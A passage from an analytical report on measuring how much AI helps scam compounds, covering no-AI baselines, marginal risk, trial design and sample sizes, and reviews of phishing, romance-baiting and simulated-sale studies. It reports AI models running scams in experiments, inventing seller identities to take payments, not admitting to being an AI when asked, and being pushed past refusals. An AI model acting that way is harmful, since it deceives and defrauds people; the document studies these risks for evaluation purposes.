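The top row assumes that the gang would keep the same staff and accept the loss, which it probably wouldn't. If Spanish-speaking victims were profitable, the bosses would recruit or traffic Spanish speakers, and the fair figure for a world without AI would be 20 handovers rather than 3. A no-AI baseline that lets the criminals adapt therefore tends to become a human-labour baseline.

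They might also turn to other victims. If the same workers could have won over 18 English speakers in the time they now spend on Spanish chats, the total without AI would be 3 + 18 = 21, and the uplift would be 9 rather than 27. The count has to include everyone the compound would have defrauded, not just the victims AI helped it reach.

For the second row, we need to know how good the older tools were. KT offers ChatGPT alongside three older translation services: Google Translate, DeepL and South Korea's Papago. The code doesn't show which one workers prefer. The older services may translate a plain Spanish sentence nearly as well as ChatGPT, but the gap could be wider for Kinyarwanda. ChatGPT can also change the tone of a message, which an ordinary translation engine doesn't do. If messages translated with ChatGPT win more trust, the gain may come from a more flirtatious tone rather than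 a better translation, so a trial would have to test the two separately.

The open-weight row changes as new models are released. The best free model today may have come out after the chatbot under study, so its figure can be higher than the one for last year's tools. An estimate made in January can be out of date by June even if the compound has changed nothing.

Human labour could realistically replace translation software for one language, but not for a hundred. A compound could find Spanish speakers, but it could hardly staff every desk for 17 countries, as Koorimannil's software in effect did. Without the software, it would probably have worked in fewer countries. Di Girolamo notes that translation widens the supply of workers as well as victims, because operators no longer need to recruit by language. In the human-labour baseline, the compound might hold different people captive, and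 perhaps more of them.

The version with AI also involves people, so the comparison is between people using different sets of tools. In 2024 somebody apparently connected with 007TG advertised for an engineer to build its messaging program. The advertisement asked for several translation engines, translation back into the original language, and a way for users to have "customer service" check a translation before it went to a target.

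### Marginal risk

The harm that one model adds, given everything else criminals could use, is its marginal risk. If S stands for all the other tools and workers available, and H for the resulting harm, the marginal risk of a model m is

H(S with m) − H(S).

This is the right quantity for a company deciding whether to release or withdraw a model, because the company controls m and not S. It is a poor measure of what AI as a whole has done. Suppose a compound makes 20 handovers a month with neither of two chatbots, and 30 with either one or both. Removing either chatbot alone changes nothing, because the other does the same job, so each has a marginal risk of zero. But removing both would cut ten handovers a month. Each company could truthfully report that its model added nothing, even though the two together raised the total by half.

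Comparing each AI release only with the tools just before it can hide a large cumulative increase. If five releases in a row each add 10% to the output of a stage, none of them looks alarming, but together they raise output by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). To notice this, a regulator needs a second baseline with a fixed date, such as the tools available in January 2024.

The baseline should also include the substitute that criminals would use, which may not be the best one that exists. There is evidence that they switch easily. 007TG's monitoring program was built to work with many models, and OpenAI found that large scam centres often try to start again after a ban. After the AP shared its findings, OpenAI banned three accounts that had supported scams. How much harm that prevented depends on what the people behind them did next, which nobody outside the operation knows.

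Other evidence suggests that habits and fears discourage switching. According to Frank on Fraud (2025), a site that summarized the insider interviews, compound workers had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models because of worries about government surveillance. The worry makes more sense for a Chinese company's online service than for a Chinese open-weight model on the compound's own computers, but a boss may not draw that distinction. The worry can't be universal, because 007TG's monitoring program could call several Chinese models. I would not assume that a compound will adopt the best free model just because it could, or that it never will.

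### Why a no-AI baseline is hard to observe

Comparing scam compounds that use AI with similar ones that don't would be the simplest way to measure what AI has added, but compounds without AI may be hard to find. Every insider whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI reported using ChatGPT daily, and the software that compounds buy to manage their accounts comes with AI tools built in. Any compounds that still work without AI are likely to differ in other ways too, for instance by targeting only people who speak the workers' own language.

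Comparing the present with the years before ChatGPT is also difficult because the industry has changed in many other ways. After a crackdown along the Thai border in the autumn of 2025, at least 25 new compounds went up inside Myanmar, according to the Associated Press. A rise in the number of victims could come from new buildings, new workers or better internet connections as easily as from better models, and there are no good records from the earlier period to separate these causes. Much of the early work also needed little skill. *Inside the compounds of Asia's $10 billion scam industry* (Wu, 2025) describes trafficked staff who spent 16-hour days texting "hello" over and over.

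Treating a sudden loss of access, such as an outage or a wave of bans, as a natural experiment would probably exaggerate AI's long-run effect, because the compound has chosen its staff and its victims on the assumption that translation works. Without the software, a Malayalam speaker can't talk to a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan at all, but given six months, the bosses could find Russian speakers or turn to victims in India. The same problem arises with the North Korean frauds. Without AI, the present operatives might lose their jobs within days, but the government used to send people with years of technical training and could do so again. AI's uplift is enormous compared with the same person working without it, but compared with the trained person who would have taken the job, it may be small or consist mainly of the extra people the government can now send.

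Victims use AI too, so a baseline with no AI at all would also remove the protection it gives them. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers were using it to run them. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that comparison, and it counts uses rather than losses, so a check that saves somebody's pension counts the same as one that only confirms a suspicion. An estimate that takes AI away only from criminals is still useful, but it describes a world in which safeguards work perfectly rather than the world before AI.

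"Without AI" is too vague a baseline. The person making the estimate should write down which tools the criminals lose, which they keep, how long they have to adapt, and whether victims and banks keep theirs. For the Spanish chats, that might read "the translation software this compound used in January 2026, with six months to recruit Spanish speakers, and no change in what victims can use."

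## Designing a trial that measures uplift at one stage

With the baseline fixed, researchers can measure what AI adds to a single stage by running a randomised trial. They assign people at random to work with or without the AI, give everyone the same task, and compare how many in each group succeed. Random assignment matters because the scammers who take up AI first may also be the most skilled or ambitious, so comparing users with non-users would mix the tool's effect with the users' own ability. Large, randomly assigned groups will have about the same average ability, so a clear gap in their results probably comes from the tool.

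### What a scam trial would compare

To measure uplift at the trust-building stage of a scam, researchers would hire operators to play the scammer and recruit volunteers to play the target. They would randomly assign each operator to work with or without a chatbot, and each volunteer to an operator. Operators without the chatbot would keep everything the baseline allows, such as scripts and last year's translation software. After a week, every operator would make the same harmless request, and the researchers would count the volunteers who agreed.

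Before the trial starts, the team should state in one sentence the effect it wants to estimate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template that names the population, the kind of AI access, the outcome, the comparison and the period. Here the sentence might read: "Among English-speaking adults, giving the operator a chatbot in addition to scripts and translation software changed the share who agreed to the request within seven days by X percentage points." A claim that doesn't fit the template, such as "AI makes scammers more persuasive", is usually broader than what the trial tested.

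Operators who ignore the chatbot stay in the chatbot group, because the sentence describes the effect of giving access. Some workers in a real compound would ignore the chatbot too.

### Three arms

A trial of a hybrid operation needs three groups: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The difference in results between people with AI and people alone is the uplift to the operation as it now runs. The difference between people with AI and AI alone shows what the workers still contribute, and so what a compound would lose or gain by replacing them with AI.

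The seven-day romance-baiting trial by Gressel and colleagues compared an AI with a person but had no arm in which a person used AI. In the trial, 46% of volunteers did what the AI asked and 18% did what the person asked. A worker with a chatbot might do about as well as the AI by pasting in its replies, worse by editing them badly, or better, for instance by catching its mistakes. The AI once forgot a volunteer's name and once introduced itself a second time. The trial therefore measures only the effect of replacing a scam compound's front-line staff with AI.

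Without an AI-alone arm, a trial can show a large uplift but not whether people using AI do worse than the AI does alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience eight sets of difficult questions and computer tasks. Access to AI raised their average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a molecular biology test, however, novices with AI scored 25% and AI alone scored 49%.

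The novices scored 28% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, while the best model scored 21%. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a few participants found the questions online, and because the models had to answer in one attempt while the people could work on a question for much longer. A fair AI-alone arm would give the models the same time and tools as the people.

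The same study describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Efficacy uplift is a ratio of probabilities, which here is only about three and a half (17% divided by 5%). Using 4.16 in a stage model would overstate the effect.

### Recording success along the way

Uplift trials are most developed in biology because governments and AI companies worry that a chatbot could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The research group Active Site ran the largest one in a physical laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of summer 2025. The novices worked without guidance for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that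 stand in for making a virus. Each task had a pass mark and an easier milestone, and three of the tasks made up the core workflow.

| Outcome | Internet and AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells: milestone | 75.3% | 64.5% |
| Growing cells: passed | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA: milestone | 28.6% | 23.7% |
| Assembling DNA: passed | 15.6% | 18.4% |
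| Producing a harmless virus: milestone | 13.0% | 13.2% |
| Producing a harmless virus: passed | 18.2% | 11.8% |

AI appears to have made no difference to the whole workflow, but it seems to have helped with smaller steps. The team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward. The best evidence is for growing cells, where the AI group passed about six days sooner on average.

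Chance may explain why the small gains did not produce more finishers. Nine of the 153 people finished, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completions between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut completions by three-quarters or more than doubled them. The DNA task was also a bottleneck, where the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. People with AI sent in their first request for materials sooner, but they got it right no more often. Recording only the final result would not have shown where AI stopped helping.

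Conversion rates taken straight from such data can mislead, because random assignment made the groups alike at the start but not necessarily at later milestones. Of those who reached the DNA milestone, 14 of 18 people in the internet group went on to pass, compared with 12 of 22 in the AI group. This doesn't show that AI did harm after the milestone, because AI may have helped some weaker people get that far, and they then got stuck.

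A stage map requires a conversion rate for each stage, so researchers should assign people afresh at the start of each. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recommend something close to this after a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. They would split a task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before. In their pilot, three of the five people with AI reached the third day on the first attempt, but only one of the five without AI did. All four passed that day, so the results provide very little evidence about whether AI helps with the work of day three. In a scam trial, researchers could reassign volunteers at the handover, so that both arms begin the later stage with equally trusting people.

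A milestone is also only useful for calculating a conversion rate if people have to reach it before they can succeed. In the virus task, 14 people with AI passed but only 10 reached the milestone. The milestone measured something different from the pass mark, which the team had lowered after the trial but before it knew which group each sample came from.

The task must also be neither too easy nor too hard. Romero-Severson and colleagues found their task too easy, partly because staff helped anyone who was stuck. If most people succeed without AI, it can raise the success rate only a little. The groups are also hard to tell apart if hardly anybody succeeds, as in the core workflow of Hong and colleagues. A larger pilot is the best protection against both problems.

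### Control groups that use AI, and other leaks

People in the control arm may use AI anyway. Hong and colleagues supplied the laptops and blocked AI tools on them and on the network, yet 4 of the 76 people in the internet group later admitted occasional use. Excluding those four didn't change any of the conclusions. In a fraud trial, where the task is to chat on a phone, people could cheat more easily.

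Measured uplift is too small when operators in the control arm secretly use AI. If a quarter of them did so and got its full benefit, true rates of 18% without AI and 46% with it would appear as 25% and 46%, and the gap would shrink from 28 points to 21.

AI can also reach the control arm without anybody cheating. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, point out that search engines now give AI answers and much online text comes from AI. They also warn that participants who know each other may share what they learn. Keeping the arms in separate rooms, as Hong and colleagues did, helps. If operators have to work together, as they do in a compound, researchers can assign whole teams to each arm instead of individuals, though the trial will then need more participants.

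Criminals are often highly motivated, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest bonuses for reaching milestones. But a bonus also gives the control arm a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants on the written tasks by the hour, with no reward for performance, which removed most of the motive to cheat but may also have reduced effort. Hong and colleagues combined hourly pay with a bonus for completing the study. For a fraud trial, bonuses with close monitoring seem the better choice, because bored operators would poorly represent people who work to quotas under threat.

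People with access to AI may also use it badly. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model work out what has gone wrong. Everyone received four hours of AI training before being assigned to a group, so any benefit of the training itself was the same for both groups. A trial with beginners will probably understate what AI adds for compound workers, because they train for weeks and some managers give them instructions that have worked before.

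The AI can change during a trial. Hong and colleagues let participants use new models as they came out, including GPT-5 in August 2025. This is realistic, but the result reflects a mixture of models. If a company wants to know the marginal risk of one model, the team should use the same version throughout.

Readers can judge these choices only if the team reports them. The STREAM standard covers automated tests of models, but an appendix gives provisional advice on uplift trials, based on interviews with people who have run them. The advice is to report how participants were recruited, their experience with AI, the models and safeguards, and the measures against leaks, and to state plainly what the sample is too small to show. Some details of a fraud trial, such as the operators' instructions, would help criminals. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing sensitive material of any kind to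 an independent body, which then vouches for it in the published report.

### How many people a trial needs

The number of people depends mainly on how rare success is. To compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, each arm needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. With 80% power, four trials in five would detect the difference if it were real. With a two-sided 5% test, one trial in twenty would report a difference, in one direction or the other, if there were none.

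Telling 18% from 46% requires 7.85 × 0.396 / 0.0784, or about 40 people per arm. Telling 2% from 3% requires 7.85 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 per arm. Late stages of a real scam are closer to the second case, because few of the people a compound contacts ever pay. With three arms, such a trial would need 11,400 volunteers, who would spend about 20,000 hours chatting if each did 15 minutes a day for a week.

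Hong and colleagues planned their trial around completion rates that proved too high. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core workflow, which would require about 75 people per arm. Experts and practised forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. At the actual rate of 6.6% without AI, a two-sided trial would need about 320 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling. The team also used a one-sided test, which can show only whether AI helps. Such a test needs fewer people but can't establish that AI made participants perform worse, as a misleading tool might.

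Two further points raise the numbers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new claims, to reduce false alarms in a young field. That would increase the 40 to about 67 and the 3,800 to about 6,500. Volunteers who share an operator also tend to have similar results, because some operators are more charming than others. If each operator chats with m volunteers, and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between operators, the sample has to grow by a factor of

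1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If each operator deals with 20 volunteers and ρ, the correlation between outcomes for volunteers with the same operator, is 0.05, the trial needs almost twice as many volunteers as it would if their outcomes were independent. A trial with only two or three operators can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the operators' personalities, however many volunteers it has.

Researchers need fewer participants if they count a more common event, such as agreeing to hear about an investment, but an increase in agreements may not lead to more payments. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should aim for detailed description rather than statistical power, because people and conditions vary so much. That makes sense for a study of ten people, which can show how AI helps but can't estimate a conversion rate precisely enough to multiply it by the rates for other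 stages.

### What changes when the crime is fraud

Nobody can ethically run a real romance-baiting scam as an experiment, so every trial differs from the crime in several ways. Some of these differences raise the measured uplift and others lower it.

The most basic difference from a real scam is that the volunteers consented. Gressel and colleagues told them they would chat with two partners in a study of how people form relationships online. An ethics board allowed the team to conceal that one partner was an AI, on condition that they explained this immediately afterwards and let people delete their data. Staff watched the chats for signs of distress. The volunteers still knew they were in a study and had good reason to think a partner's request would be safe, which raises agreement in every arm. But the team also screened out people in severe distress, whom a scammer might have found easier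 to persuade. Gressel and colleagues argue that their mostly university sample was better with technology than typical victims, so the trial understates the danger. That is plausible, but the safe setting may have raised agreement by more than the choice of sample lowered it.

Using an app installation as the stand-in for payment also raises agreement. Installing a free app takes a minute, while a victim may lose a retirement fund, so the 46% figure can't be used to estimate how many people would pay. The effect on the ratio between the arms is harder to predict, because a large request might raise doubts about either partner. The human partner also recommended a puzzle app while the AI recommended a productivity app, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. Assigning the apps at random would have removed this bias, whose direction is unknown. A closer stand-in might ask volunteers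 to risk part of their fee, which the researchers would return at the end.

The instructions required volunteers to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. Real targets can stop replying, and most do, so the rule raises success in both arms and hides any difference in how well the partners hold people's attention. Suppose that without this rule, 60% of volunteers would have kept talking to the AI and 30% to the person. If the trial's rates applied to those who stayed, 28% of all volunteers would have agreed to the AI's request and 5% to the person's, and the ratio would rise from 2.6 to about 5. If the two shares were reversed, the rates would be 14% and 11%. Volunteers sent the AI far more messages than they sent the person, which suggests the first case is more likely, but the rule makes it impossible to be sure.

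Even with the rule, 10 of the 32 volunteers withdrew, and the analysis left them out. Counting them as refusals would lower the rates to about 31% and 13%. The ratio would hardly change, because each volunteer had both partners, so a withdrawal removed one person from each side. In a trial with separate groups, more people might leave one group than the other, and excluding them could create a difference or hide one. Hong and colleagues avoided this by counting everyone who left as a failure.

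Giving each volunteer both an AI partner and a human partner means the trial needs fewer volunteers, but it also lets them compare the two. A volunteer with an attentive AI partner may find the human dull and spend less time talking to them. A scam victim usually has no second partner for comparison, so this design probably exaggerates the AI's advantage.

Hired partners are also poor substitutes for criminals. The human partners in this trial were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their normal work. They lacked a scammer's months of practice, which makes the AI look better by comparison than it should. But a worker in a scam compound may be exhausted and talking to dozens of people at once. A hired partner with few chats could do better than that worker, which would make the AI look worse than it should. Only a trial that matched the workload could show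 which of these opposing biases is larger.

Lastly, all the volunteers spoke English, so the trial did not measure the AI's help with translation, one of its routine uses in the compounds. A trial in one language will understate the uplift for a compound that targets people whose language its workers don't speak.

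## What trials have found at each stage

Researchers have tested AI at three of the four stages of a scam, and as an adviser to criminals who do the work themselves. Most of these tests compare AI with a person or make no comparison. Only one of the main trials, on phishing emails, included people working with AI, as they do in the scam compounds.

### Lure: the 2024 spear-phishing trial

Spear phishing is phishing with a message tailored to one recipient. It depends on a stranger clicking a link in a first message, much as a romance-baiting scam depends on a stranger replying to one. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 101 people to four arms, emailed them, and counted who clicked the link. The participants were recruited around universities and had signed up for "targeted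 marketing emails". GPT-4o looked each person up on the web, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the AI emails. The counts below are the ones that fit the published percentages.

| Arm | Email | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Text adapted from ordinary spam | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Human expert | One email by experts, sent to the whole arm | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| AI alone | A separate email for each person | 14 of 26 (54%) |
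| Hybrid | The same, with researchers free to correct it | 14 of 25 (56%) |

The trial is strong evidence that the three better emails beat ordinary spam, but much weaker evidence that AI equals a human expert. With about 25 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between AI and the experts extends about 28 percentage points either way. The experts also wrote only one email, an invitation to join a research project, so their result depends on how appealing that invitation was. Participants had also told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which helped the AI find the right person. It picked the wrong one in only 4% of cases, but a criminal with just a list of names would probably see more mistakes.

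The click rate in the hybrid arm was two percentage points higher than with AI alone, with 14 clicks in each arm. The researchers changed very little in the hybrid emails, so this small difference is weak evidence about how much people can add to AI. According to the journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers discussed how to make the emails more credible and relevant, and intervened when they saw a problem. They corrected the research for 8% of the emails and the text of 48%, but three-quarters of the text changes were minor, such as a different word. In an arm of 25, that means two emails with corrected research and three with larger text changes, so at least 20 people received roughly what the AI would have sent by itself.

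Even perfect corrections could hardly have produced a detectable difference. If all five people who received substantially changed emails had clicked, instead of the roughly 54% expected without the changes, the click rate for the whole arm would have risen by about nine points. Reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 470 people per arm. It is reasonable to conclude only that two specialists found little to fix in the emails of a good 2024 model. The trial did not test another kind of hybrid, in which a compound worker writes a rough draft and asks a chatbot to polish it.

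AI had a clearer effect on time. Researching and writing a tailored email by hand took the researchers an average of 34 minutes over four attempts. They give two figures for the hybrid method, a little under three minutes and a little over four, so one person could send about eight to thirteen times as many emails. This assumes that the criminal would otherwise tailor every email, but the experts' shared invitation did just as well with almost no work per recipient. Heiding and colleagues expect such an email to fail with a larger and more varied group, which is plausible. For a list of students, though, AI may add little to the number of emails a criminal could already send with one good template.

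These results are now out of date. In 2023 the same researchers had judged that three-quarters of the AI emails they examined needed changes to be credible or relevant, but in 2024 they judged that none of the fully automated emails did. Human editing had apparently become much less valuable within a year, and the models have improved for two more years since.

### Lure: what later studies add

A much larger experiment contradicts the finding that AI matches human experts. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, targeted 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular phishing training. AI-written spear phishing drew clicks from 10.0% of recipients, while spear phishing written by a person drew clicks from 24.2%. Generic emails did about equally well whether AI (3.7%) or a person (4.1%) had written them.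 (The 10.0% is a share of emails sent. As a share of emails delivered, the measure used for the other groups, it is 10.4%.)

The experiment compared emails written by a senior phishing researcher with emails written by AI. The researcher spent five minutes reading about each of 100 targets and two minutes writing. The AI emails came from open-weight models that the team ran on its own machines and chose without much comparison, and the team regards the AI result as a lower limit. The 2024 trial used a stronger commercial model, and its human-written email was the same for every target. Both differences favoured AI in that trial, so the two results may conflict less than they appear to.

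In the larger experiment, the AI emails were less effective individually than the researcher's, but they brought in 330 clicks compared with the researcher's 24 because many more were sent. They cost about three cents each. At seven minutes per email, the researcher would have needed about 386 hours to write to all 3,310 people in the AI group.

Czybik and colleagues report that AI personalization multiplied the click rate by 2.74, but this is probably too high. Staff with no public information online could only be sent generic emails, and they clicked less often than their colleagues. A fairer comparison uses staff who had public information but were randomly chosen to get a generic email. Between 5.6% and 7.6% of them clicked on the AI-written generic email, depending on how much information was available. Compared with this group, personalization raised the click rate by about half. The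 group had only about 300 people, so this estimate is uncertain too.

All the employees had been warned that a phishing exercise was coming, which should have lowered the rates. The university's spam filter let every message through, which a criminal can't count on. Each generic group got only one message. The person's was a password request and the AI's was a survey invitation, so the near-tie between the groups is based on just two emails.

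More personal information didn't make the AI emails more effective. Staff with the most public information clicked on the tailored emails only about half as often as everyone else. They may be warier, but the models also drew less directly on the facts when they had more to work with. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) showed 180 American workers AI-written phishing emails with four levels of detail about their jobs. Each additional level raised the odds that a worker would choose "open the link" by 28%, which roughly doubles the odds from the lowest level to the highest. But requests through an unusual channel made people suspicious, and so did wrong or vague details, which is another possible reason the extra information didn't help with the staff. The participants had supplied the details themselves, so the emails started from better information than a web search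 usually provides. They also knew that every email was fake, and they reported only what they thought they would do.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) reports that 11% of 108 older volunteers fell for AI-written phishing emails. The study didn't test human-written emails for comparison, so this result can't show what AI added.

These studies provide only a range, not a usable number, for what AI adds to the lure of a romance-baiting scam. Replacing a skilled writer with AI left the success rate unchanged in one trial and cut it by more than half in another. Replacing a generic message with an AI-tailored one multiplied the success rate by 1.5 to 4.7. None of the studies tested a friendly text to a wrong number, where the recipient gives up nothing by replying and the sender knows almost nothing about them.

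### Screening

None of these studies tests whether AI is better than a person at choosing whom to pursue. The nearest evidence is the web research in the 2024 phishing trial, which produced accurate and useful profiles for 88% of participants. But screening involves more than finding out where somebody works. Gressel and colleagues learned from insiders that compounds also look for loneliness and eagerness to talk, which they judge mostly from the first few conversations. A worker who misjudges these traits can waste weeks on somebody who will never pay. AI could therefore affect the whole operation through screening, but without a direct test, an estimate for this stage has to rest on expert judgement.

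### Trust-building: the seven-day experiment

The best evidence on trust-building is the seven-day experiment by Gressel and colleagues, whose design is discussed in the previous section. The AI agent ran on GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025). The researchers measured how much the 22 volunteers trusted each partner and counted how many installed the recommended app.

The AI earned more trust than the person in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026), with average scores of 3.78 and 3.31 on a five-point scale. If the two really inspired equal trust, a gap at least this large would appear in fewer than one trial in a hundred (p = 0.007). The advantage was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and for feeling connected during the conversation (p = 0.020). The AI also scored higher on reliability (p = 0.076) and on a separate measure of trust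 online (p = 0.085), but chance could more easily explain those gaps. Someone deciding whether to send their savings may care more about reliability than warmth, so the emotional scores could overstate the AI's value to a scammer.

The compliance result, 46% for the AI against 18% for the person, has attracted more attention but is statistically weaker. Only 10 volunteers complied with the AI and 4 with the person. Every volunteer had both partners, so only those who agreed to one request and refused the other help to show which partner was more persuasive. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of these people would be as likely to favour the person as the AI.

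The strength of the result therefore depends on how many volunteers complied with both partners, which Gressel and colleagues don't report. An exact test, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly, gives these p-values:

| Complied with both | Only with the AI | Only with the person | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
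| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

In the top row, all six people who treated the partners differently complied only with the AI. The probability of six coin tosses all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. If nobody complied with both partners, the split is ten to four, which is much more likely to happen by chance. The result therefore passes the conventional threshold of 0.05 only if everyone who complied with the person also complied with the AI. That may well have happened, since some people install whatever a friend suggests, but it can't be confirmed from the published percentages.

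The difference between the two apps may also matter. The person recommended a game, while the AI asked for help trying out a program it claimed to have written. Many people would do a friend that favour even if they had no interest in a new game. The researchers told Greenberg that identical requests would have made the volunteers suspicious.

The human partners were briefly trained university staff rather than experienced scammers, and no group had people sending AI-drafted replies, so the trial did not measure how much a compound worker would gain from them. That gain depends on why the AI did better. If its advantage came from replies that always showed attention and interest, a worker who pastes them in might gain most of it, but if it came from having time to talk, a worker with dozens of other chats might gain much less. The volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, which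 fits either explanation.

Only one of the 22 volunteers worked out unaided that one of their two partners was an AI. Once the researchers revealed this, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which partner it was. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, as scam victims often see the warning signs only afterwards. The volunteers may also have missed signs that were there all week because they had no reason to look for them. In that case, the AI's advantage could shrink as people come to expect AI in online dating.

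Newer models might be more persuasive or less willing to take part. Anthropic told Greenberg that it now tests every model on simulated romance scams before release, and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of cases. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers conversations that include the request for money, rather than the friendly chat before it. In their own recent checks, Claude Opus 5 never admitted to being an AI when simply asked, but did when asked more forcefully. Neither side's figures measure how much victims trust the newer models, so the 2025 experiment, despite its faults, remains the better guide to that.

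### Extraction: simulated sales

No trial has tested AI against people in the last stage of a romance-baiting scam. The closest recent evidence comes from a much smaller fraud. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, examined the "free item, just pay delivery" scam, in which a seller offers free furniture online, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. In November 2026 she had ten current models play the seller in 1,200 conversations with buyers also played by models. The buyers had four personalities, from credulous to guarded, and each seller model had 30 conversations with each type.

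The buyer paid in 737 conversations, or 61% of the total, which includes those in which the model declined to play the scammer. Grok 4.7 refused all 120 of its conversations, and Meta's Muse Spark stopped to warn the buyer in nearly half of its own. In the 1,004 conversations where the model stayed in its role as the seller, the buyer paid 73% of the time.

Most of the resistance came from the guarded buyer, who wanted proof that the seller was a real and findable person and paid in only 21% of the conversations that the seller played. The credulous, "progressive" and cautious buyers paid in 87% to 92%. Each type made up a quarter of the conversations, and the overall rate of 61% depends heavily on that mix. If nine in ten buyers had been guarded, with the rest split equally among the other types, the overall rate would have been about 23%.

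The 21% is also an average over ten models with very different results. Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 took 46 of the 50 payments from guarded buyers, mainly by inventing an identity for the seller. Each had 30 conversations with guarded buyers, so together they succeeded about half the time. GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 took nothing from guarded buyers and usually agreed to accept payment on delivery instead. A criminal will choose the model that works, so this average is a poor estimate of what a criminal could get.

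These percentages can't be used as conversion rates for human victims. Squire points out that the buyers were designed to be persuadable, with instructions that specified what would make them pay, and that they knew they were in a simulation. The same model played both sides of each conversation, so a high score could come from a skilful seller or a gullible buyer. The trial also had no human sellers, so it doesn't measure uplift. Having trained people play the seller against the same simulated buyers would at least provide a comparison without endangering anyone.

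OpenAI's MakeMePay, an older test that the company has used in its models' safety documents, also sets two models against each other. As Squire describes it, one plays a con artist and tries to get money from the other, which has just been given $100 and told to spend it rationally. The score records how often the second model pays and how much. MakeMePay measures how persuasive a model is when told to manipulate someone, while Squire's test checks whether a model will run a familiar scam at all. Windfall money in a game is probably easier to give up than earnings, and MakeMePay also has no human con artist for comparison.

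Other simulated victims have been far harder to cheat. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 18,648 conversations between models in English and Chinese, covering ten kinds of fraud. The scammer succeeded in only 4.1% to 5.4% of conversations, and the victim recognized the scam in about a third. Their victims had instructions to behave like ordinary people in a possibly suspicious situation, while Squire's buyers badly wanted the furniture. The models and scams also differed, so how much each factor contributed is unknown. But the success rate of a simulated scam evidently depends a great deal on how researchers set up the victim, since one test found 61% and the other about 5%. Yuan and colleagues warn against using their rates to estimate how well real scams work, and the same caution applies to Squire's.

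These simulations show that many current models will carry a simple fraud through to the payment, the stage that scam compounds have kept for people. But stealing a $70 delivery fee is very different from stealing a retirement fund, and none of the simulations covers the repeated deposits of a romance-baiting scam.

### Advice to a human criminal

AI can also help a criminal by answering questions. Mai and colleagues ran 20,088 evaluations, described in the first section, and found that most answers contained little or no ready-to-use material.

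A second scale measured whether the answers gave a criminal better information than a web search. Of the answers, 67.5% were refusals or no better than basic search results, and 7.5% gave detailed guidance or better. The remaining quarter fell in between, at a level experts defined as organizing information more efficiently than manual research. These answers taught a criminal little that was new, so part of the uplift from advice may be saved time rather than greater skill.

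The test's main weakness is that it used experts' judgement in place of an actual web search. The team also fixed the questions in advance, whereas a real criminal would follow up on a useful answer. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and the team used only simple attempts to get round refusals. More persistent users, or users of later models, might get more help than the team found.

The type of criminal described in the questions, from an unskilled individual to an organized group, made little difference to the scores. Some criminals could still benefit more than others, because the scores rate only the answer and don't account for what the person already knew. A beginner working alone might learn a lot from an ordinary explanation of how romance scams work, but the manager of a scam compound would already know it.

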